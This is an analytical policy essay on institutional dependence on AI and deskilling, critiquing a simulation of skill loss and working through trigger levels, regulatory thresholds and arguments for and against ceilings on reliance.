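K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy each other with strength δ, and D̄ is the average share that people delegate. The factor D(1 − D) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

The paper's baseline values are α = 0.05 and β = 0.03 per time step. At a skill of 0.8, people who delegate a tenth of their work gain about 0.007 from practice in one step and lose 0.002 by forgetting, so their skill improves. If they delegate half, they gain 0.004 and lose 0.012, so their skill declines. The AI's advantage over them then grows, which leads them to delegate more.

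If K is below 1, the model has two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. A boundary separates the two, and people end up in the state on their side of it.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

To find the threshold, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation, and repeated this for AI of different capabilities.

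| AI capability (K) | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill drops most steeply when AI capability is about 0.85, a level called the critical threshold. Near that level, a small improvement in AI would cause a large loss of skill.

However, the equations have no special value at 0.85. According to the paper's supplement, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their work stay close to full skill for any K below 1. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10%. With the baseline values γ = δ = 0.5, their delegation rises from the first step whenever

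0.5(K − 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.1 > 0, or K > 0.7.

At a K of 0.85, they were therefore already moving towards dependence when the simulation began, and practice could prevent it only if their skill grew fast enough. Park and colleagues attribute the threshold to random variation, which pushes some people across the boundary. Under either explanation, the 0.85 threshold depends on the people and their starting point as well as on the AI. A hospital whose doctors are highly skilled and rarely delegate would have a higher threshold than one whose doctors already rely on AI.

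Park and colleagues report that the threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the model's settings. They note, however, that these ranges come from an earlier round with different baseline values. Varying the settings also cannot show whether the equations are right.

### Mandatory practice and periodic failures

Park and colleagues also used the simulation to test a rule that people do some of their work without AI. At a K of 0.90, with AI failing in 5% of steps, average skill ended at 0.159 without the rule and 0.305 when people did 20% of their work unaided. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but people started at 0.8 and still lost more than 60% of their skill. The paper treats 0.5 as the minimum for resilience. Only the strictest rule it tested, 40% unaided work, kept average skill above that level, at 0.528.

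Even this result depends on how much of the remaining work AI can do. When skill is low, learning outpaces forgetting only if α(1 − D) is greater than βD, ignoring the small contribution of ε. The share people delegate must therefore be below

α ÷ (α + β) = 0.05 ÷ 0.08 = 62.5%.

Under the skill equation, people who practise on 20% of their work and delegate the rest eventually end up with less than 1% of full skill. The simulation gives a better result at least partly because it assumes that AI can take over only about 70% of tasks. If AI could do everything, the same rule would preserve very little skill. The 62.5% is uncertain because it depends on how quickly people learn compared with how quickly they forget, and the paper does not measure both rates for any profession.

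The paper also claims, surprisingly, that people end up with more skill when AI fails periodically. At a K of 0.90, average skill was 0.127 with AI that never failed and 0.346, or 2.7 times as much, with AI that failed in a quarter of steps. The supplement describes similar runs with much higher figures, about 0.35 with failures in 5% of steps and 0.60 with failures in 15%, so the size of the effect is unclear even within the model.

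The failures help only because they force people to practise, and a workplace could get the same benefit by scheduling practice for quiet days. If people used AI whenever it worked, average performance would be 0.90 with perfect AI and 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.346 = 0.76 with AI that failed a quarter of the time. So the extra skill does not make up for the failures.

*Managing the Human Fallback* separates the AI's capability, which determines how much output a firm gives up when a worker practises, from its reliability, which determines how often the firm needs the worker to take over. As AI gets more reliable, a firm has less reason to have its staff practise, even though they would then cope worse with the rare failure.

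### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, GPS users and pilots. For each study they took one figure for how much skill people had lost and one for how long they had used the technology, and calculated

β = −ln(1 − share of skill lost) ÷ time.

For the Polish doctors, a 21% drop over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 per week. The paper acknowledges that a good fit does not test the model, because the formula can reproduce any single drop exactly. Testing the model would require at least one more measurement of the same people at a different time.

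Some of the drops are also doubtful. The Polish result may have had causes other than AI, and the Turkish students had mostly failed to learn the mathematics rather than forgotten it. The paper's figure of about a 30% loss for GPS users comes from a correlation between GPS use and poorer spatial memory, which measures how closely the two vary together, not how much memory anyone lost.

The paper treats a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill, but the two can differ greatly. If 38 out of 100 pilots fell one point below the pass mark, the average loss of skill could be tiny. If all 100 lost a third of their skill but still passed, the failure rate would be zero.

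The rates are also in different units. Park and colleagues say they differ by a factor of about 25, but that figure compares 0.047 per classroom session with 0.002 per month. The doctors' rate is equivalent to about 0.087 per month, 43 times the pilots' rate. Since the simulation doesn't specify whether a step is a week or a year, nobody can tell from it when a real hospital or airline would lose its skills.

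The paper's largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the share of people on the internet as the measure of delegation. That share includes people who use the internet for messages or videos, and almost all the scores predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The pandemic, changes in teaching and many other factors could also have affected the scores.

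The model explained 94.6% of the variation in scores with three adjustable numbers. Fitting a separate straight line for each country explained 98.1% but used 30 adjustable numbers, so the paper's statistical comparison favours the model. However, the model also needs a starting score for each country, and the paper does not count these among the three.

More importantly, the PISA test leaves out the equation for delegation. Park and colleagues took delegation from the internet figures instead of letting it respond to skill. The two stable states and the threshold depend on that response, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for them. Park and colleagues themselves call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

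It is also hard to establish where actual AI stands relative to 0.85. Park and colleagues divide AI models' scores by human experts' scores on a general-knowledge test, a programming test and the American medical and bar exams. The average ratio is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Using a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its ratio to 0.83, below the threshold.

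These tests are mostly short questions with known answers, so they are a poor measure of how well AI could run a ward or settle a disputed claim. They also can't distinguish among newer models, because the paper caps each ratio at 1 and GPT-4.1 already reached that cap on two of the four tests. In the paper's model, a K of 1 means that everyone ends up completely dependent, whatever their starting skill, and a high exam score is not enough to justify that conclusion about a profession.

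### How long recovery would take

Park and colleagues argue that people who have lost a skill can hardly ever regain it. They estimate that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 steps even if people stopped using AI, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their own equation gives much shorter times.

When people delegate nothing, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears, which leaves

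dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

To find the time, divide both sides by (H + ε)(1 − H) and use

1 ÷ [(H + ε)(1 − H)] = [1 ÷ (H + ε) + 1 ÷ (1 − H)] ÷ (1 + ε).

Integrating from no skill to a level h then gives

time = ln[(h + ε) ÷ (ε(1 − h))] ÷ (α(1 + ε)).

For h = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, recovery takes about 4.6 ÷ α steps. With the paper's α of 0.05, that is 92 steps rather than 2,000.

The paper's longer time comes from 1 ÷ (αε), which is based on how slowly people learn when they have no skill. But they learn faster as they improve, and at a skill of 0.1 they already learn about ten times as fast as at zero. Reaching 0.5 takes 92 steps, and only 42 of them come after skill reaches 0.1.

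| ε | Steps to half of full skill | Steps according to 1 ÷ (αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |

Recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so making ε ten times smaller adds roughly 50 steps at the bottom of the table instead of multiplying the time by ten. Results elsewhere in the paper, where Park and colleagues varied ε directly, support this. Recovery took 28.0 steps at an ε of 0.25 and 77.8 steps at 0.01, so it took only 2.8 times as long when ε was 25 times smaller.

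The claim about centuries fails for the same reason. If a decade is 100 steps, people who start at a skill of 0.8 and delegate everything fall to 0.04. If they then stop using AI, they return to 0.5 in 59 steps, or about six years, and to 0.8 in 86 steps, or under nine years. With a different number of steps per decade, the return to 0.5 still does not take much longer than six years. These times are only as reliable as the paper's values for learning and forgetting, but those same values cannot support a recovery lasting centuries.

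The loss can still last for either of two reasons. The first is that people may keep delegating. In the model, someone with no skill and access to good AI has no reason to practise, and even someone who delegates only part of their work recovers little skill unless that share drops below 62.5%. An institution in this position could recover but never starts, perhaps because its rivals still use AI or because its clients would get worse service while staff relearned the work.

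The model treats the learning rate, α, as fixed, but the teachers may also disappear, and people learn more slowly without them. Recovery time is proportional to 1 ÷ α, so if learning became ten times slower, recovery would take 920 steps instead of 92. Park and colleagues recommend keeping ε above about 0.10 through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 would halve the recovery time, but protecting the learning rate matters more. An institution can do both by keeping a few people who practise the work and teach it.

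### Signs of steady and sudden decline

Whether skill declines steadily or collapses depends largely on how people decide what to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a similar model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Skill settles at a single level if the share of delegated work is fixed, but it can settle at either a high or a low level if people delegate more because AI-assisted work appears to go better. Better AI can then make the low-skill outcome more likely, while delegation looks beneficial for longer.

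The same is true of the skill equation from Park and colleagues. Any loss of skill is fastest at first and then slows if delegation is fixed, but it can speed up if delegation rises as skill falls. An institution can look for this difference in its yearly tests of staff working without AI. The invented scores below are the share of cases that staff in two offices complete to standard.

| Year | Office with steady decline | Office with accelerating decline |
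|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 86% | 91% |
| 2 | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 79% | 82% |
| 4 | 77% | 70% |

After two years the second office has the higher score, but its yearly loss has grown from 1 point to 12, while the first office's has shrunk from 6 points to 2. These yearly losses are more informative than the latest score, which alone would lead a manager to worry about the wrong office.

Another sign is the share of work that staff delegate to AI. If it rises most among the people whose unaided scores have fallen, the office has the feedback that can lead to a collapse. If a rule keeps the share constant, skill may still fall but is more likely to level off. The office can measure the share from its records of AI use, without a drill.

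The spread of scores can reveal a problem before the average does. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models users who consider only their short-term benefit and shows that they can separate into groups with distinct skill levels. An average of 80% might mean that everyone scores about 80%, or that half the staff score 95% and the other half 65%. In the second case, some people may already have become dependent, and the office's ability to work without AI depends on the others staying.

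Park and colleagues also suggest watching for slower recovery, a warning sign that researchers have found in other systems close to a tipping point. An office could have staff practise each year until they return to their earlier standard, and record how many days that takes. If they need two days one year, four the next and nine the year after, the skill is getting harder to restore even if they reach the same score each time.

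Detecting these signs requires more testing than most offices would otherwise do. A test of 120 cases has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too wide to detect the second office's loss in its first two years. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 860 cases. An office that can't test that many could combine several years' results, but it would then take longer to notice an accelerating decline.

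Fallback capacity can also fall suddenly without any feedback between skill and delegation. It may drop within a day if an office switches off its old software or its last two teachers retire. Yearly skill tests would not predict this, so the office also has to keep count of the people who can teach the work and the systems they would need.

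## Setting ceilings and the levels that trigger action

An office that tests its staff every year still has to decide how bad the results must get before it acts. It needs a ceiling on its dependence and a lower level that triggers work on a remedy.

### Calculating the trigger

Suppose a ministry decides that no more than 30% of its decisions may depend on AI. Its dependence share is growing by one percentage point a month, and retraining its staff takes ten months (invented figures). The share will grow by ten points while the staff retrain, so the ministry has to start at 20%. In general,

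trigger = ceiling − growth rate × time the remedy needs = 30 − 1 × 10 = 20%.

The time the remedy needs includes any delay before the first training session. If the ministry measures its dependence only twice a year, the share may have passed the trigger almost six months before anyone finds out. Allowing for that delay lowers the trigger to 14%. If officials then take three months to approve the budget, the trigger falls to 11%.

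The rule also depends heavily on the growth rate. If growth doubles to two points a month just after the ministry starts retraining at 20%, the share will reach the ceiling after five months and 40% by the time the staff are ready. To stay within the ceiling at that rate, the ministry would have to start at 10%. It should therefore use the growth it expects during the remedy, which may be much faster than last year's if it has just signed a contract for a new AI system.

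Even past growth is hard to measure. Suppose the ministry's last two readings, six months apart, were 14% and 20%, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Growth appears to be one point a month. But the errors in the two readings combine to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which over six months is 0.7 points a month. True growth could be from 0.3 to 1.7 points a month. At 1.7 points, the trigger should have been 13%, and the ministry has already passed it. Readings a year apart would halve the error in the growth rate, but the ministry would have to wait longer.

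Growth may also speed up as dependence spreads. If the share grows by 5% of its current level each month, a 20% share rises by one percentage point in the first month but reaches 32.6% after ten months. The trigger is then 30 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or 18.4%.

Some remedies are too slow for any trigger to work. If growth is two percentage points a month and rebuilding a lost skill takes two years, the rule gives a trigger of 30 − 48 = −18%. A negative trigger means the ministry can't wait for a warning sign and has to maintain the skill from the day it introduces the AI.

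Even a remedy that arrives on time may not last. If retraining lowers the share by five points and growth continues at one point a month, the ministry is back at its ceiling five months later. It then has to repeat the training regularly or slow the growth, for example by requiring a tested fallback before any department adopts another AI system.

### Choosing a remedy that fits the measure

A ministry whose dependence share reaches 20% knows that it should act, but not how. To decide how, it needs the more specific measures, each with its own limit and trigger. When a lower figure is worse, as with test scores, the limit is a minimum and the trigger is set above it. The figures in this table are invented.

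| Measure | Limit | Monthly change | Remedy and time needed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest provider's share of AI work | At most 50% | +1.5 points | Second supplier, 4 months | 44% |
| Cases staff complete to standard without AI | At least 85% | −0.5 points | Retraining, 10 months | 90% |
| Recovery time in drills | At most 48 hours | +1 hour | Maintained alternative system, 8 months | 40 hours |

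A firm with low provider diversity needs a second supplier, preferably one with a different model on a different cloud. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the firm's applications and the model, so that the firm can replace the provider without rewriting each application. Avoiding features that only one provider offers also makes switching easier.

Low fallback competence calls for retraining and regular practice. If the staff are competent but too few, the institution needs more people or a simpler procedure. Long recovery times call for an alternative system that someone keeps up to date, such as a rules engine for the bank with the AI payment monitor.

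A remedy for one problem may do little for another. A second AI supplier doesn't help a bank that has to stop using AI altogether. Retraining staff is little help when the AI is a fraud monitor that scores a million payments a day, because no team could review that many. The bank would need the rules engine to narrow the payments down to a number its analysts could handle.

### What a combined score leaves out

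A manager might prefer to combine all these measures into a single score. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a detailed formula of this kind. They work at a research lab of the bank Santander, and their procedure helps a company decide which jobs to automate. It rates each job from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing knowledge that people gain through experience and can't fully write down (K), becoming less resilient (R), breaching present or future regulation (L), and losing the trust of customers and staff (T). The combined score is

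0.30K + 0.25R + 0.30L + 0.15T.

Two very different jobs can get the same score, as these invented ratings show.

| Job | Knowledge | Resilience | Regulation | Trust | Combined score | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling disputed claims | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Keep experts who practise and teach |
| Routing payments | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Build a backup |

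The formula also gives little weight to the fallback. Resilience is itself a weighted sum of three parts, and one of them, recovery, depends partly on whether a manual backup exists. Losing the backup raises the recovery rating by about 0.29. Recovery makes up 0.35 of the resilience rating, which makes up 0.25 of the total, so the combined score rises by

0.29 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.025.

A company could therefore scrap the only manual backup for a critical job and see the score rise from 0.41 to about 0.44. Assessors also record on the form only whether a backup exists, so an untested one counts as much as one that staff use every month.

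The weights are a matter of judgment. They were agreed within the lab in early 2026, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call their order an editorial choice. The procedure recommends human supervision when the combined score reaches 0.60, so the choice of weights can change the outcome. With the published weights, a job rated 0.68 for knowledge and resilience and 0.45 for regulation and trust scores 0.58, and the company may automate it fully. With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, the same job scores 0.61, and the procedure recommends supervision.

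The procedure first compares each risk with a limit of 0.70, and the outcome depends on which risks exceed it. People keep the job if the risk to knowledge or resilience is too high. If the problem is regulation, AI does the work under human supervision, and if the problem is trust, people decide with AI's help. The procedure uses the combined score only as a last check, to catch jobs with several fairly high risks. This is a reasonable use, since the score can prompt a closer look without deciding the remedy. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have not yet shown that either the limits or the weights predict actual failures, but they report that a study of past automation decisions is under way.

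Their paper also comes close to a trigger rule. It projects each rating forward by adding an assumed yearly change and checks whether the decision would be different after one, three or five years. In its example, a job has a regulatory rating of 0.62 that rises by 0.05 a year. The rating is 0.67 after one year and 0.77 after three, so the company may automate the job now but must reassess it in year three. But the rating passes 0.70 after only

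(0.70 − 0.62) ÷ 0.05 = 1.6 years.

The scheduled reassessment comes 1.4 years too late, although the quarterly reviews that the procedure requires for automated jobs might catch the problem sooner. If a remedy took a year, it would start under the trigger rule when the job's rating reached 0.65, after about seven months.

The projection also assumes that the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year, mainly because AI becomes more reliable. This fall is doubtful for a job whose staff would practise less as failures became rarer. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have not calibrated these yearly changes against data or built the projection into their software.

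### Thresholds that already exist

No existing rule limits how much of an institution's work may depend on AI, but governments and industry bodies set thresholds for relying on a single supplier and for practicing a skill.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms' technology providers (DORA) | First tests at 10% of firms of one type, and of their assets | Regulators oversee the provider |
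| UK critical third parties | No number; failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it | Regulators oversee the provider |
| Indian payment apps | 30% of transactions over three months | The app must stop signing up new users; not yet enforced |
| EU strategic raw materials | 65% of yearly consumption from one country, by 2030 | Benchmark for policy |
| American pilots carrying passengers | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | The pilot may not carry passengers |

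Under DORA, EU regulators decide whether a technology provider is critical by considering how its failure would affect financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. A supplementary regulation from 2024 sets thresholds for the first tests, including whether the provider supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms of one type, such as insurers, and whether those firms hold 10% or more of the total assets of that type of firm. A provider above these thresholds can keep its customers, but regulators can inspect it and make recommendations, as they now can with the 19 companies they named in 2025. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a provider that has not dealt with serious risks.

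The British regime works similarly but has no numerical threshold. The Treasury may designate a provider if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and must consider how essential the provider's services are and how many firms use them. Regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. In July 2026 Shelby still described the designation of large AI and cloud companies as something observers expected. Both regimes start supervision at a certain level of reliance but don't stop reliance from growing.

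The closest thing to a ceiling is India's limit on payment apps. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people pay from their bank accounts using different companies' apps. In November 2020, NPCI announced that no outside company's app could handle more than 30% of the network's transactions over any three months. According to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline*, an app that reaches the limit must stop signing up new users, but its existing users can keep paying with it.

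NPCI gave apps already above the limit until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to 2024 and again to 31 December 2026. By early December 2026 it was reportedly considering a third extension but had not announced one, according to CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty*. In October 2026 the app PhonePe had 45.1% of transactions and Google Pay 31.9%, down from 47.7% and 37.4% two years earlier. At those rates, Google Pay would fall to 30% in about eight months and PhonePe in more than eleven years.

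Some apps had already passed this ceiling when NPCI set it, so a trigger could not have helped them. NPCI is also trying to help smaller apps grow. Outlook Business' *PhonePe, Google Pay Combined UPI Market Share Drops Below 80%* reports that NPCI approved 20 new companies in 2024 and plans to let smaller apps offer some features first. A new fee on larger payments could give small apps money to attract customers, but NPCI has postponed it. Khaleej Times' *Big to get bigger* (2026) reports that the fee would also bring the two leading apps about $900 million a year.

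The cap limits reliance on any one company but not on the network. If the network failed, people could not pay through any of the apps, however evenly they shared the market. PhonePe's chief technology officer argues that the apps are completely substitutable, so the risk to the system is "a solved engineering problem". That may be true of the software, but if PhonePe failed, the other apps would still need enough capacity to serve its customers.

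The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets its 65% benchmark for the EU as a whole, so it does not forbid a company from buying all its lithium from one country. The benchmark applies to each relevant stage of processing, because ore may come from many countries while one country refines nearly all of it. A benchmark for AI would similarly have to cover cloud services and models as well as finished products.

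American aviation rules require pilots to keep practising. A pilot who wants to carry passengers must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days as the only person handling the controls. Flying on instruments requires six instrument approaches within the previous six months, as well as practice in holding and tracking a course. Pilots who do not meet these requirements lose the privilege automatically, without anyone having to prove that they have become unsafe, and can regain it by practising.

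A similar rule could require claims officers to settle a certain number of cases without AI every quarter before they count towards the office's fallback. This would be easy to check, but it would measure practice rather than competence, since a poor decision would count as much as a good one. The number would also need to be based on evidence. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of work without AI was not enough for people to keep most of their skill.

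### Must anyone be able to work without AI?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how laws provide for stopping an AI system and what happens afterwards. Perez finds that neither the continuity rules nor the AI laws he reviewed require an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI.

For continuity rules, this finding rests on four American documents: the security rule for health data, two standards for the electricity grid and a handbook for bank examiners. They cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery. The finding is plausible for these four, but they are too few to support a claim about continuity law in general, and Perez does not list DORA or the British resilience rules.

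Those two regimes probably do not contradict the finding. A British bank must stay within its impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, whatever technology it uses. If it loses its AI provider, it can comply by switching to another. It would need a way to work without AI only if the scenario ruled out every AI system it could switch to in time, for example because a serious flaw affected them all. A supervisor could therefore create the duty that Perez finds missing, without any change in the law, by requiring banks to test that scenario.

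Perez's survey of AI laws covers forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, seven of which contain binding requirements about stopping AI. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Because the Act leaves backup plans optional, a hospital may be legally required to switch off a system without ever having been required to prepare for working without it.

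The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, comes somewhat closer. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring companies to be able to move an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. Congress has not passed it, and an operation moved to an earlier version would still depend on AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has new AI guidelines for all financial institutions. It adopted them on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and the parts on life cycle controls for AI systems and on firms' capabilities apply from October 2028. The authority's announcement of its 2025 proposal, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence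 (AI) Risk Management* (2025), describes the part on capabilities as covering the capabilities and capacity that firms need to use AI. A bank could improve these by hiring machine learning engineers while becoming less able to work without AI.

Guidance for infrastructure deals more directly with keeping services running. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumps in a waterworks. The agencies warn that AI models in these systems can drift over time and that AI can lead staff or systems to bypass safety processes. They want operators to manage these risks so that infrastructure remains available and reliable. The document is guidance, so it does not in itself oblige a waterworks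 to keep people who can run the pumps by hand.

Perez proposes a direct duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of essential service during an AI interruption. For a hospital, this could mean still being able to assess which patients need care most urgently. The law would set the minimum, and each institution would choose its own fallback. The duty would not limit how much AI an institution used on an ordinary day.

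### How institutions can game the measure

Once exceeding a ceiling has consequences, managers have a reason to lower the measured figure instead of the dependence itself. Suppose the ministry's ceiling is 30%, but 350 of its 1,000 daily decisions (35%) depend on AI. It hands 100 of those 350 to a contractor and stops counting them. The share falls to 250 ÷ 900, or 28%, even if the contractor uses the same AI. To prevent this, the ministry has to count every decision for which it remains responsible, whoever makes it.

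A badly designed exemption can have the same effect without any dishonesty. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning when AI fully handles tasks that account for at least 80% of the time in a process, unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one task. In their example, a lender triggers the warning by automating all five steps of issuing a loan. If the law requires a person to supervise the credit assessment, the automated share is still 80%, but the exemption prevents the warning, even though that person may be unable to do any of the other four steps.

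Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that a company could adjust the weights and limits until the procedure approves the cheapest option. They therefore recommend recording each change with a date and the name of whoever approved it. That makes it harder to change the formula unnoticed, but a manager can still choose convenient inputs, several of which are opinions on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers have not yet tested whether two assessors would give the same ratings. Unannounced drills run by outsiders are harder to manipulate.

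### False alarms

Random error can also set off a trigger. Suppose the ministry's true share is steady at 18% and its trigger is 20%. If its monthly readings have a margin of error of 3 points, each reading has about a 10% chance of reaching the trigger. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. Waiting for two high readings in a row reduces that chance to about 9%, but delays a justified response by a month.

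The number of false alarms the ministry should accept depends on what they cost. Suppose retraining costs £300,000 and exceeding the ceiling would cause £3 million of harm. If retraining would prevent all of that harm, it is worth starting whenever the chance of exceeding the ceiling is above 10%. The ministry may therefore be right to act on alarms that are usually false.

It can make such alarms cheaper by responding in stages. After one high reading, it might measure again and bar departments from dismantling any fallback. After a second, it could start retraining. The first stage costs little and prevents the changes that are hardest to reverse.

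### Who should set the numbers

An institution knows best how long its own remedies take, but it has an incentive to underestimate it. If the ministry claims that retraining takes four months when it actually takes ten, its trigger rises from 20% to 26%, and the share reaches 36% before the staff are ready. A supervisor should ask how long the last round of retraining took, and use that figure until there is a better one.

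It also matters who decides that an institution has crossed a threshold. Perez finds that AI laws often leave this to the regulated company. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, an organisation monitors a high-risk system by following the provider's instructions, and the Act gives it no independent means of finding risks. Among the laws Perez surveyed, only South Korea's and Vietnam's have risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgment. South Korea's trigger is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and Vietnam's is a state authority's finding of serious harm.

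Regulators are better placed to set the minimum service level, because the public bears much of the harm when a service fails. Perez argues for separate rules in each sector, since an hour's interruption has different consequences in a hospital than in a bank. Regulators also have to set any limit on reliance across a sector, because one bank can't make others switch providers.

An international ceiling would be premature. The Financial Stability Board found in 2025 that authorities still had no agreed definition of AI. A ceiling of 30% would be much stricter in a country that counts simple statistical models as AI than in one that counts only generative models. The board encourages national authorities to develop formal measures with domestic stakeholders. These measures would at least give each country a consistent series for estimating growth.

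Perez recommends that a regulator plan how it would work without any AI system it might order institutions to stop using. If its staff used that system to process reports from banks, the order would slow their work just as the banks began sending more reports.

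## The argument for ceilings and the objections to it

A ministry can calculate a trigger for any ceiling it chooses, but it needs a reason to have a ceiling at all. The argument for one has five premises:

1. Dependence on AI grows without anyone deciding that it should.
2. Dependence becomes costly to reverse.
3. An institution is likely enough to lose its AI, or to have to switch it off, for the risk to matter.
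4. Measurement can warn the institution in time.
5. A ceiling costs less than the loss it prevents.

The argument depends on all five claims. A ministry that accepted all but the one about cost, for example, could still decide to tolerate occasional failures.

### Dependence that nobody chose

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "enfeeblement" for the gradual loss of human abilities that results from many sensible decisions to delegate. Social Europe compares the problem to pollution, where regulators learned to measure the total load instead of testing each source separately. The EU's AI Act still assesses AI systems one at a time.

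An opponent can accept all this and deny that it is a problem. Nobody decided that offices should depend on email either, and few people want a ceiling on email. Unplanned growth is not harmful in itself, so the premise supports only the conclusion that someone should have to make the decision. A ceiling would force that decision, because a department wanting to exceed it would have to ask permission and give reasons. A rule requiring a named executive to approve each newly dependent service would do the same without a numerical limit.

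### How hard it is to go back

The American defence department's removal of Claude gives some idea of how hard it is to reverse dependence on an AI system. In early March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Staff and contractors had six months to stop using the company's products. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

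In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration and the first deployments of other advanced models adapted for military use. A spokesperson has since confirmed that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The process took about seven months.

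An opponent could cite this as evidence that reversal is manageable, since a huge organisation did it in well under a year. But the department could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, which an institution that lost its AI overnight could not do. The department also moved classified work to other AI models, so the case provides little evidence of how hard it would be to return the work to people, which could take years if they had lost the skill.

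### Why there is no ceiling on electricity

Modern societies depend almost completely on electricity, yet they set no ceiling on that dependence. Instead, they secure the supply with spare power stations, several transmission routes and crews who can restart the grid. An opponent of ceilings might argue that if AI became as reliable as electricity, a ceiling on dependence on AI would be just as pointless.

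The record of outages partly supports this objection. Most interruptions so far have lasted hours, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models during the 19 days without Fable 5. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely an institution is to lose all its AI for a month. Attackers can use AI too, which is one reason to expect longer losses. Shelby cites a joint statement from May 2026 in which the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury warned that the most advanced models' cyber capabilities already exceed those of a skilled human practitioner, at greater speed and scale and lower cost.

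Electricity is also easier to replace than AI. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produced it, while a replacement model may behave differently and need weeks of testing. Unlike electricity, an AI model can also start giving wrong answers, and an institution may then have to switch it off even though its provider could keep supplying it. A secure supply therefore deals with only part of the risk.

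Societies prepare for the loss of electricity where it would endanger lives. Hospitals keep generators, for example, although nobody limits how much of the country runs on the grid. The comparison with electricity is therefore a good argument against a single national ceiling on AI, but it also suggests that each essential service should have a fallback.

### Whether the warning would come in time

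Ordinary management figures may not show that risk is growing. In *The Flattening*, Hatmi (2026) simulated firms that adopt AI without managing its risks. Their average errors fell by 38% and their productivity rose by 54%, but their worst quarterly losses grew by 56%. The simulation shows how averages could hide such losses, but it doesn't measure how large the losses are in real firms.

Testing how staff perform without AI measures the right thing, but an opponent can object that such tests are too imprecise and too slow, since an office may adopt a new AI system within weeks. Keeping count of competent staff and of backup systems that work helps, but it can't predict that a manager will scrap the backup next month. The institution needs an approval rule for decisions like that, because measurement would detect the loss only afterward.

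### When a ceiling stops paying

Suppose a ceiling obliges a benefits agency to keep one more service able to run without AI. The staff, practice and old software cost £1 million a year. (All the figures in this comparison are invented.) The agency can catch up after a loss of up to two days, so the fallback saves nothing in that time. From the third day, it prevents £500,000 of harm a day. If p is the yearly chance of a loss and L is its length in days, then for losses longer than two days

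average yearly saving = p × £500,000 × (L − 2).

| Yearly chance of a loss | 1 day | 12 days | 22 days | 62 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £0 | £0.1m | £0.2m | £0.6m |
| 5% | £0 | £0.25m | £0.5m | £1.5m |
| 10% | £0 | £0.5m | £1m | £3m |
| 20% | £0 | £1m | £2m | £6m |

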